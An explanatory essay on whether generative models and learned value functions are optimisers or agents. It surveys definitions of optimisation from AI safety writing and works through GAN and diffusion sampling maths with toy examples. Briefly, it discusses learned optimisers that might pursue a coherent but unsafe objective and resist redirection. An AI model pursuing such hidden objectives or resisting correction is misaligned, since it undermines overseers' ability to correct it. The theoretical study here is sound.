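# Whether generative models and learned value functions count as optimisers or agents

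## The two kinds of model and the question about them

A generative model is a trained model that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data, such as pictures or passages of text. A learned value function is a trained model that takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good the situation is. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether either is an optimiser (roughly, a system that pushes outcomes towards some target) or an agent (roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals).

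The researcher Katja Grace wrote an essay comparing learning human values with learning human faces. In an online discussion of the essay in October 2022, Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, described two functions. Function A maps noise to realistic pictures of human faces. Function B maps predicted future states of the world to utility scores close to those a human would give. Cannell wrote that neither function is an optimiser. Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this was true but irrelevant, because the reason for wanting B is to pick out the futures it scores highly.

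Whether these models are optimisers matters because many arguments for AI risk are about optimisers. A system that searches hard for whatever does best on a slightly wrong objective may find something extreme that nobody wanted. If generative models and learned value functions are not optimisers, those arguments need at least one further step to apply to them.

### Networks, losses and samples

In practice both A and B would be neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable parameters. The basic unit of a network multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the results and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are 1, the bias is −1.5, and the unit outputs 1 when the sum is above zero and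 0 otherwise. The sum is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes the logical operation AND. With a bias of −0.5 it computes OR. A large network stacks many layers of such units, and its weights and biases determine what it computes.

Networks take in and output pictures as lists of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs 30,000 numbers, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. A network for function A would therefore output a long list, while a network for function B would take in a long list and output a single number.

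Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Developers choose a dataset and a loss function, which is a formula for how badly the network currently does on the data, and then let an algorithm called gradient descent reduce the loss. At each step the algorithm changes every parameter θ by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss J:

θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ

Here ε is a small number called the learning rate. Hanada compares the process to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball will end up at a low point, though not necessarily the lowest one. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the pattern its developers had in mind. If several of the dogs in a training set are huskies photographed in snow, the network may treat snow as a sign of a dog.

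The other two notions come from probability theory. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. A sample is one outcome drawn according to those probabilities, such as the result of a single coin toss.

A common way of fitting a distribution to data is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose a coin comes up heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If its probability of heads is p, then the probability of that result is

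1140 p¹⁷ (1 − p)³

For a fair coin, this probability is about 0.001. It is highest, about 0.24, at p = 0.85, so the method returns 0.85. Finding that value required a search over possible values of p, but the result is only a model of a biased coin, and tossing a biased coin involves no search.

Generating pictures works on the same principle, with far more parameters. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) uses the example of horses. Many different pictures of a horse are plausible, some more probable than others, and no single one is best. To generate a horse is to draw a sample from this distribution. Since nobody can write down the true distribution, training adjusts a network until its own distribution is close to the one the training examples came from.

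### Three common generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. After training, the generator can produce pictures without the discriminator.

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from corrupted examples. Dieleman explains in *Perspectives on diffusion* that a program produces a picture by filling a canvas with random noise and then repeatedly updating it with the network's predictions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this gradual refinement, from coarse structure to fine detail, with older generators that map noise directly to data.

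An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far the network computes a probability for every possible next token; a program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it, the whole text has probability 0.01.

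The network in a language model outputs a probability distribution over words, and a separate algorithm chooses a word from it. An algorithm that turns a network's outputs into a finished sample is called a sampling procedure, and the user can change it without changing the network's weights. In a language model, a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the procedure picks the most probable word, and higher temperatures give more varied text. Diffusion models also have sampling procedures. Lu notes that diffusion and autoregressive models both build their output in steps, and that recent hybrids combine the two. There is little to examine in a GAN beyond the network, because it generates a sample in one pass, but language models and diffusion models run the network inside a loop, and a conclusion about the network does not automatically apply to the loop.

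### Three things called a value function

Cannell's function B is a utility function over world states. In decision theory, a utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. B is a hypothetical network that would score whole predicted futures about as a human would. The value functions that developers train have narrower inputs.

One of them is the reward model, which developers use to adjust language models to human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the reward model to give scores that fit these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, writes the reward model as r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. It writes the language model as a policy, π(y | x), the probability of producing response y to prompt x. The reward model is separate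 from the policy and only scores the responses that the policy produces.

The other belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour so as to receive more. A textbook that happens to share its title with the previous work, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), defines the value function as the expected total of future rewards from a given state s:

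V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = s ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is one point at step 3, the value of the starting state is 0.9³, or 0.729. The Q-function gives the same kind of forecast for a state and a first action.

A reward model and a value function of this last kind both give a score, but a reward model's score grades the answer it is given, while V's score is a forecast. That forecast can depend on the policy that will make the moves, so the same chess position may be worth a lot to a grandmaster and very little to a beginner. B resembles a reward model in that it grades its input, but that input is a prediction about the world, which another part of the system has to supply. Anyone who asks whether "value functions"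 are optimisers should therefore say which kind they mean.

### Training, the finished model and the larger system

People who ask whether a model "optimises" may be asking about its training process, the finished model, or a larger system that uses it. The answers can differ, and much of the disagreement over generative models and learned value functions arises because people switch between these questions without saying so.

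Almost everyone would call training optimisation, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss, but the trained model is not necessarily an optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. In their example, a bottle cap is a product of optimisation because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water in a bottle, but the cap runs no search of its own. They say much the same of image-classifying networks, at least in general.

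Cannell was talking about the finished model, whose weights are fixed after training. The question is what sort of computation it performs when it receives an input, and calling it a generative model or a value function does not answer that. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system whose designers built a search through possible future states into the calculation of its Q-function. TreeQN's Q-function meets the definition by giving a number for a state and an action, and it computes that number by planning. So "a value function is not an optimiser" cannot be true by definition. At best it is true of most value functions, or of a value function considered only as a mapping from inputs to numbers.

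A system built around a model can do things that the model does not do alone. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which developers build by wrapping a language model in a program that allows long-term planning. The program keeps files of beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language and determines how the model processes them. In one such system, a simulated town called Smallville, the program records each character's experiences in a "memory stream" and feeds the day's important memories into the model, which produces a plan for the next day. The same model could be used on a website that writes birthday poems, without a memory stream or daily plans. It is debatable whether Smallville's characters are agents in any serious sense, but the debate has to be about the whole system, including the files and program.

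Gao's reply to Cannell is about this level. Gao grants that B by itself is only a function, and considers what happens once somebody selects futures by their scores. The two statements are compatible. Gao and Cannell disagree about which one matters for safety, and the answer depends on how people will build systems around such functions.

### A toy world

An example small enough to write out in full helps to keep these things apart. Consider a world in which every picture is a string of ten bits, such as 0110100010. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such strings. Four of them count as faces:

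- 0010110100
- 0100110010
- 0110000110
- 0111001110

All four read the same backwards as forwards, since faces are roughly symmetrical, but so do 28 strings that are not faces. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce a face with probability 4/1,024, or 1 in 256.

The toy generator draws only from the four faces, each with probability 1/4. Its noise is two coin tosses. Two heads give the first face on the list, heads then tails the second, tails then heads the third, and two tails the fourth. This generator is a small example of function A, and maximum likelihood could have produced it. Suppose the training set holds twenty faces, five of each. A model that gives the four faces probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ gives this training set a probability proportional to (p₁p₂p₃p₄)⁵. This is largest when each probability is 1/4, so the other 1,020 strings have probability zero.

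The toy value function, which stands in for function B, is a table of 1,024 rows, each containing a string and a number. If training went well, the faces have high numbers and most other strings have low ones. But the string with the highest number is not guaranteed to be a face. A table fitted to a few examples might have captured little besides symmetry, much as the network in Hanada's example relied on snow.

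The table takes a string and returns a number, so getting a face from it requires an added procedure. One procedure reads all 1,024 rows and returns the string with the highest number. This is a search, whatever we call the table, and if the highest-scoring string is not a face, the search will return that string every time. Another procedure draws three strings from the toy generator and returns the one with the highest number in the table. It also selects by score, but it can only return a face, however wrong the table is about the other 1,020 strings.

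## Definitions of an optimiser

Writers on AI safety have defined optimisers by the results they reach, how they move towards a result, or the calculations they perform. Even a simple object such as a bottle cap counts as an optimiser under some of these definitions but not others, so it is unsurprising that people who apply them to neural networks disagree too.

### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* to look only at outcomes. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

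optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each additional bit means a target half the size.

In the toy world of ten-bit pictures, suppose the ordering ranks the four faces equal first and the other 1,020 strings equal last. A system that always produces a face hits a target of 4 strings in 1,024, or 1 in 256, so its power is 8 bits. If the ordering has a unique best string and the system always finds it, the target is 1 string in 1,024 and the power is 10 bits.

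Optimisation power in bits is meaningful only relative to a stated ordering. A procedure that reads the whole value table and returns the string with the highest number has 10 bits of optimisation power, measured by the table's ordering. If that string is not a face, the procedure has 0 bits measured by the ordering that puts faces first, because every string ranks at least as high as a non-face.

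The toy generator scores 8 bits, although it only turns two coin tosses into one of four strings. A large number of bits is therefore not enough to make something an optimiser in any interesting sense. Yudkowsky adds that calling a system an optimiser is worthwhile only if this improves our predictions and no simpler description does as well. Saying that a coin which always lands heads "wants to land heads" fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Systems typically pass the test when we can foresee the outcome but not the steps that lead to it. For example, a beginner watching a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will win.

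Yudkowsky accepts that this condition depends partly on the observer. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as moving parts might never need to think of people as optimisers.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates the measure using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing. The number of bits then measures how unlikely a result at least this good would have been under that distribution. A face scores 8 bits when the default is ten fair coin tosses, but 0 bits when the default is the toy generator's own output, which is always a face.

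The number of bits does not measure how hard a task is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only answers are all ones and all zeros, and finding either counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet writing the program is much harder. Someone replied that all-ones looks easy only because a person immediately sees the short program for it. Anyone who could only test random strings would find a song sooner.

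Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a huge installation around the sun to check that the coin is gone. The ordering of outcomes has only two ranks, heads and not heads, so the score doesn't reflect the AI's other effects on the world, and a low score doesn't guarantee modest behaviour.

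Using utilities, which measure how much better one outcome is than another, might improve the definition. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that measures every utility from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible enough imaginary outcome, even one with zero probability, can make the measured power of everything else as low as we like. The essay doesn't find a version that avoids such problems.

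### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint, another writer on AI safety, defines an optimising system by how it changes over time. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so even if something disturbs it along the way.

Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2, or about 1.414. The program starts with a guess of 1 and improves it by gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first six guesses are 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413. If someone interrupts the program and changes the current guess to 1.8, the next two guesses are 1.354 and 1.399, and the program still ends up at √2. Most software does not recover like this when somebody overwrites its data. The basin of attraction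 is limited, however, and after a change to −1 the program settles at −1.414 instead.

For Flint, being an optimising system is a matter of degree. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it, but it is a weak one because a small barrier will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands many more disturbances. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest.

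The definition applies to the whole system, and no single part has to do the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers after losing a branch, but no separate component steers the rest. Flint also gives an example of an AI system that is not an optimising system. It is a network that identifies faces in a single pass, which is close to Cannell's two functions. A single pass has no tendency to return to a target after a disturbance.

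A solver that works by algebra is a difficult case for this definition, because it solves optimisation problems without making a sequence of improving guesses. To find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10, it differentiates to get 2x − 6, sets this equal to zero and obtains x = 3. Changing a number partway through will usually make the answer wrong.

Flint's definition could count the algebraic solver as an optimiser if we treat the computer's starting state as the starting configuration, since running the program takes the computer from there to a state in which 3 is in memory. But the definition would then also count a program that prints 3 without calculating anything. If we require recovery from disturbance, which distinguished the square-root program, the algebraic solver fails the test.

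### Search for a high-scoring candidate

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its algorithm. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish whether a system is an optimiser. For example, a program that searches a table of strings and their values, then prints the string with the highest value, is an optimiser under this definition, but a program that has the same string stored in advance and prints it is not, even though their outputs are always identical.

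Suppose engineers spend months computing the best move in millions of positions of a board game and store the results in a table. A program that looks up its moves in the table may be unbeatable, and an opponent could not tell it from a program that searches. The program is still not an optimiser by this definition, although the computation that filled the table was. The same distinction applies to amortised optimisation, in which a system learns answers in advance so that it need not search later. The algebraic solver isn't an optimiser either, because it never compares candidates, even though it has the objective in explicit form.

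A table can play as well as a system that searches, but Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they assume that a system which searches is likely to have a coherent objective. They worry about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If a system without search can push towards a coherent objective, then showing that a generative model does not search would not show that it is safe.

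### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to Hubinger and colleagues. He thinks the word "optimiser" covers two different activities.

Simulated annealing is an example of selection. The algorithm constructs a candidate, evaluates it, and tries again. It can try any candidate, trying one does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. Even a filter that accepts some items and rejects others performs selection, though a single round cannot achieve much.

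A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It has sensors and steering, but it makes only one flight, so it cannot try several and compare them. Each adjustment affects what it can do next. We can still say that it hit a small target, but only relative to flights that never took place. Stating its optimisation power therefore requires deciding which flights were possible and what an unguided missile would have done. In simulated annealing, by contrast, the candidates and the objective are defined in the program.

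The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but not control. Demski agrees that the bottle caps it excludes are nothing to worry about, but thinks it also excludes much more powerful things. A thermostat, for example, corrects the temperature without searching. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, achieving difficult goals in a difficult environment without having those goals written down in any one place. A guided missile might even have a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula. A chess program does both selection and control, since it chooses its moves by search and has to play each game well as it comes. Demski suspects that systems start to resemble agents before they contain any search.

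When a controller contains a search, success in the search does not guarantee success in the world, because the search finds options that look good in the controller's model, while the results depend on the world itself. This distinction applies to function B, Cannell's hypothetical scorer of futures. Picking the predicted future with the highest score is selection, and acting to bring it about is control. A mistake in the predictions or the scores causes damage only when somebody acts on the choice.

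Demski does not find a sharp line between selection and control. Selection usually gets better feedback than control, but gradient descent, a selection process, often gets noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Judging only the final result doesn't quite define selection either, because evolution is a selection process and works on creatures that have to survive in every generation. Demski ends by considering whether selection and control are instead two ways of analysing a system. If so, it makes sense to ask both what a trained model compares internally and what it steers.

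### Bottle caps, livers and metal bars

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used Demski's bottle cap example against the definition that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be with the system absent or doing something random. A bottle cap would be an optimiser by that definition, because more water stays in a bottle with a cap on. Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions excludes the bottle cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is all the description we need. Filan was uneasy about that answer because it seems to exclude any system whose behaviour we can work out from its source code.

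The liver was Filan's harder example, because it has no short description. Without a liver, its owner would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else a liver could do that would make its owner richer. The tempting definition therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that the liver is optimising its owner's bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, and ideally let us recognise an optimiser from its source code before running it.

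Flint answers both examples without looking at algorithms. A capped bottle keeps water in, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return, so the basin is no larger than the target set and the bottle is not an optimising system. The liver is part of a person trying to earn money, and that person together with the surrounding economy is an optimising system. Flint thinks there is generally no answer to which part of such a system does the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan later said that a liver does optimise some things, since it keeps conditions in the body stable; the complaint was only about calling it an optimiser of income. A useful definition therefore has to specify what a system optimises as well as whether it optimises.

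A hot metal bar left alone will reach an even temperature, and will do so again if someone warms one end. If a configuration is a pattern of temperatures along the bar, the target of an even temperature is one pattern out of very many, and the bar looks like an optimising system. If a configuration is instead an exact arrangement of the bar's atoms and their motions, the target is no longer small, because almost every arrangement with the same total energy has a nearly even temperature. Flint uses this second way of counting to argue that the universe's drift towards disorder does not by itself make it an optimising system.

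The verdicts on the six cases are as follows.

| Case | Bits | Recovery from disturbance | Internal search | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Many, but a simpler description will do | No | No | No |
| Liver | Many, even for income | Only as part of a larger system | No | Of body chemistry, not income |
| Ball in a valley | Many, but a simpler description will do | Yes, weakly | No | No |
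| Metal bar | Depends on how we count states | Depends on how we count states | No | No |
| Lookup table of good moves | Many | Only together with the game | No | Yes, while it plays |
| Algebraic solver | As many as any perfect solver | No, on the strict reading | No | Doubtful |

The lookup table and the algebraic solver both do as well as a search would, without searching. They matter most for trained models, because a network that returns an answer in one pass could resemble either of them.

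### Who chooses the states and the target

Flint's definition compares the sizes of two sets of configurations, so applying it requires deciding what counts as a configuration. Suppose an engineer adds twenty spare memory bits to a machine and makes the machine reset them to zero at every step. The spare bits go from any of about a million settings to a single one, and return to it if anyone changes them. By the definition, the machine has gained twenty bits of optimisation, although it does nothing new of interest. With enough spare memory, almost anything could count as an arbitrarily powerful optimiser.

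The usual reply is to choose the simplest adequate description of the system, which would leave out unnecessary parts. This rules out the silliest cases, but reasonable people may still disagree about which description is simplest.

A similar problem is that whether something counts as an optimising system can depend on which target set we choose. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimising system, since it does not return to its old orbit after a push. But air resistance gradually brings a low satellite down. If the target set is "wreckage on the Earth's surface", the satellite moves towards it from a wide range of orbits, and small pushes do not prevent this, so the same satellite would count as an optimising system.

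Measuring optimisation in bits requires a choice of default distribution, and commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that this makes optimisation a fact about the observer. An observer who knows more is surprised by less, so one who knew everything would apparently find no optimisers at all. A reply in the same discussion uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, then the robot is credited with 11 bits for tidying it. Somebody who becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy should credit the robot with more bits, so knowledge does not always reduce the figure. Instead of imagining what would have happened without the robot, an experimenter can also prepare the same untidy room twice and put the robot in only once.

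I find no weakness in that reply for robots, but it is harder to apply to a tree, which has no part we could remove to see what happens without the optimiser.

The remaining objection is that we can invent an objective after the fact for any system, whatever it did. Hubinger and colleagues give a general recipe, which is to define an objective that equals 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a brick maximises such an objective. A practical form of the problem arises in the study of brains. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers set a brain a task and assume that it performs the task optimally, in order to infer what it computes. For most systems that nobody built, we have no known objective to start from. *A Framework for Objective-Driven Dynamical Stochastic Fields* (2025) avoids the problem by making it an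 axiom that every entity in the system has an objective. This is legitimate in a mathematical model, but it does not help us find out which real systems have one.

Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to specify the objective against the bits of output it explains. Suppose a device prints one ten-bit string, and we say that it was aiming for exactly that string. Naming the string takes 10 bits and explains only 10 bits of output, so we have gained nothing. If the device prints the same string five times, naming it once explains 50 bits. But "it always prints this string" explains them equally well without mentioning aims. Describing the device as having an aim starts to be useful when it reaches the same end by different routes, especially from starting points we have not seen before.

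### Retargetability

Some researchers hope to identify optimisers by asking whether a small change would make a system pursue a different target, a property Flint calls retargetability. A robot that carries a vase to one corner of a room will carry it to another corner if someone alters a few numbers in its memory. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, because we would have to alter the genes in all its cells to make it grow leaves of a different shape.

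This helps with invented objectives. A small component that we can change to redirect the whole system is good evidence of what the system was aiming at before, so we no longer have to infer the target from behaviour. The brick and the bottle cap have no such component, and no small change will make the metal bar settle at an uneven temperature.

The square-root program passes easily, because replacing the 2 in its formula with a 3 makes it find the square root of three. The algebraic solver failed the test of recovery from disturbance, but giving it another formula redirects it just as easily. A program that searches the toy value table also passes, since raising the number in one row can make it return any of the 1,024 strings. The lookup table of game moves does not pass, because someone would have to rewrite it row by row to make it play to lose.

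Being easy to redirect isn't enough to make a system an optimiser. A photocopier will copy whatever page we put on the glass, and nobody thinks it is one. Flint's version of the criterion excludes the photocopier by requiring that the system still be an optimising system after the change, with a basin of attraction, a target and recovery from disturbance. A text-to-image generator is harder to classify. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the prompt changes the picture, but whether this is a new target or just a new input depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

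The retargetability test could also lead us to overlook a dangerous system. Suppose a system has one fixed aim, spread so widely through its workings that no small change could redirect it. It might resist disturbance extremely well, but it would score badly on the test because it is hard to redirect, which would also make it harder to correct.

### Recent attempts at a formal definition

Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of agents, is trying to make these definitions more rigorous. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Altair writes in *About this wiki* that there are very few statements about the field that most researchers would accept without changes.

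*Order-theoretic optimization* sets out Dovetail's own proposal, which uses only two orderings, time and a ranking of the system's states. A system is optimising if its state moves up the ranking over time. This definition needs neither utilities nor probabilities, but we cannot use it alone to tell which of two systems is optimising more strongly. If we add probabilities, Dovetail measures the change in bits. In the toy world, a system that moves from a random-looking string to a face gains 8 bits.

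In Dovetail's terminology, an optimising system need not contain an optimiser. An optimiser is a particular region of the system to which we can attribute the optimisation, and a ball rolling downhill has no such region. Dovetail accepts that many dull systems count as optimising systems, including everything that settles into a stable state, and regards agents as the more interesting special case. It also accepts that the ranking of states comes from outside the system. Any movement goes up some ranking, and the group lists such trivial targets among the cases that a good definition has to clear up.

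Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take a different approach, although all four belong to Dovetail (two of them, Cymbalista and Faustino, also belong to the University of São Paulo). They define an optimiser as a mathematical function with three inputs: an amount of optimising power k, a target value function g, and a starting probability distribution p over states of the world. Its output is a new distribution over those states, and it has to satisfy four conditions:

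- With zero power, the distribution stays as it was.
- More power never lowers the expected value of g.
- As power grows without limit, the probability that g exceeds any level below its highest possible value approaches 1.
- As power grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches its highest possible value.

The last two conditions are equivalent if g is bounded. Otherwise they can differ, because a system might put nearly all the probability on worthless states and a tiny probability on ever more valuable ones, so that the expected value rises while the likely result remains worthless. The third condition rules this out.

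One function that satisfies the definition is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the toy world, suppose g is 1 for a face and 0 for anything else, and all 1,024 strings start equally likely. The probability of a face is then 0.4% at k = 0, about 37% at k = 5 and about 99% at k = 10. Another function that satisfies the definition always picks a highest-scoring state when k is above zero, like the program that searches the whole value table.

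Every optimiser in this sense is retargetable because g is an input. The definition gives no test for physical objects, because it doesn't say how to identify g and k in a liver or a trained network. It does distinguish the parts of Cannell and Gao's example. A learned value function can serve as g, a generative model can supply p, and the optimiser is the procedure that combines them. To supply p, the generative model must give every state a nonzero probability, which the toy generator does not.

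## Whether drawing a sample is optimising

Cannell argued that function A, the face generator, is not an optimiser because it does not search for the most probable picture. To check this, we need to know how the generator turns noise into a picture. The simplest case is a generator that runs on its own, with nothing choosing among its outputs.

### One pass through a GAN

StyleGAN, a GAN known for its realistic faces, starts from a list of 512 random numbers called latents, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network passes these numbers through its layers once to produce a picture, without generating or comparing alternatives. The same list always gives the same face, apart from some fine detail such as the placement of individual hairs.

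There is maximising in the training. In the original version of the method, one formula serves both networks:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that picture x is real, and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from the latents z. The first average is over real pictures and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it.

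If the discriminator never changed, the generator would do best by turning every z into whichever picture D rates as most likely to be real. But the discriminator is trained too, and would soon learn to reject a picture that kept turning up. In theory, training reaches equilibrium only when generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones, and the best discriminator then gives D = 1/2 for every picture. Some GANs do end up producing the same few pictures repeatedly, which developers call mode collapse and treat as a fault.

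### Removing noise in steps

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a clean picture x₀ and adds noise to it:

x = x₀ + σε

Here ε is a list of standard Gaussian random numbers, one for each number in the picture, and σ is the noise level. The network predicts ε from x and σ. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean picture, so predicting the noise and predicting the picture are in effect the same task, as Dieleman points out.

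Many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one. The prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a picture is a single pixel, equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the noisy value is 0.5. If σ is 1, the best estimate of the clean value is 0.46, which is not a possible picture. If σ is 0.5, the best estimate is 0.96, because a noisy value of 0.5 is now much more likely to have come from +1. With real pictures and heavy noise, the average is a blur, so a sampler works in many steps instead of jumping straight to the estimate.

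The best estimate also shows which way to go. Let p_σ be the distribution of noisy pictures at noise level σ. Then

∇ log p_σ(x) = (best estimate of the clean picture − x) / σ²

The left-hand side is the gradient of the log density, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its log density fastest. (For continuous quantities such as brightness, probability density replaces the probability of a single outcome.) *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a network can learn this direction without learning how probable any picture is. If we multiplied every density by ten, the gradient would stay the same. The network therefore doesn't need to calculate a score for ranking pictures.

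The usual mathematical description of the process treats time as continuous. Adding noise follows the equation

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where f is a steady drift, which in many versions shrinks the picture towards uniform grey, dw is a tiny random kick, and g sets the size of the kicks. A second equation describes the same process in reverse, from pure noise to a picture:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

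Time now runs backwards, so dt is negative. The f term undoes the drift. In the next term the minus sign and the negative dt cancel, so the canvas moves towards more probable pictures. The last term adds fresh noise.

Adding noise may seem an odd way to remove it, but the last two terms have to balance. Dieleman describes a deterministic alternative that has no noise term and only half the push:

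dx = [f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt

Individual canvases take different paths under the two equations, but the distribution of canvases at each moment is the same.

The Langevin update is a simpler procedure for drawing from one fixed distribution p:

x → x + η ∇ log p(x) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is a small step size and ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves x uphill in log density. Without the noise term, this would be gradient ascent, and x would climb to the nearest peak and stay there. The noise keeps x moving, and in the long run the fraction of time x spends in each region is close to that region's probability under p. Some diffusion samplers use updates of this kind while lowering the noise level in stages.

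### The mode and the typical sample

The network supplies the gradient of log density, and the sampler follows it while adding noise. With the right amount of noise, the sampler draws a sample from the distribution rather than finding the point of highest density, which is a reason not to call log density its utility function.

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time and 100 heads almost never does.

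StyleGAN's latents, which are drawn from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian, are a more extreme case. The log density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2, so the mode is at the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each. Samples therefore lie about √512, or 22.6, from the origin, and nearly all lie between 20 and 25. The density at the mode is about e²⁵⁶, or 10¹¹¹, times as high as at a typical sample. Even so, the chance that a sample falls within 10 of the origin is less than 1 in 10⁹⁰, because that region has far less volume than the region where most samples lie.

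The Langevin update moves away from the mode even when it starts there. With η = 0.01, x is about 3.2 from the origin after one step, about 21 after 100 steps and about 22.7 after 500. If we remove the noise term and start from a typical sample instead, x is only 0.15 from the origin after 500 steps. The update without noise is maximising log density, but the sampler isn't, because it leaves the point where log density is highest.

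The reverse-time equation depends on the same balance. Suppose that clean pictures are single numbers from a standard Gaussian, and that adding noise has raised the standard deviation from 1 to 10. The full reverse-time equation brings it back to 1. So does the deterministic version with half the push, which divides every number by 10. If we keep the full push and drop the noise, every number is divided by 100, so the results have a standard deviation of 0.1 and cluster around the mode.

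### Which face is the most probable

The difference between modes and samples came up in the 2022 discussion after Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, remarked that the "faciest possible thing" an AI could produce would not look very human. A commenter called cfoster0 took the phrase to mean the point of highest density in the generator's latent space, which you can find by setting all the latents to zero. cfoster0 did so with a version of StyleGAN and posted the result, a normal human face.

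David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the density should be taken over pixels instead of latents. The two densities can have different modes, because a generator stretches some regions of latent space and compresses others. For example, if a generator has one latent z and outputs eᶻ, the most probable latent is 0, which gives an output of 1, but the density of the outputs is highest at about 0.37. Even over pixels, the "most probable picture" is undefined until somebody chooses a scale for measuring brightness, since changing the scale can move the mode. Drawing a sample does not have this problem, because the same random numbers give the same picture whichever scale we use to describe it.

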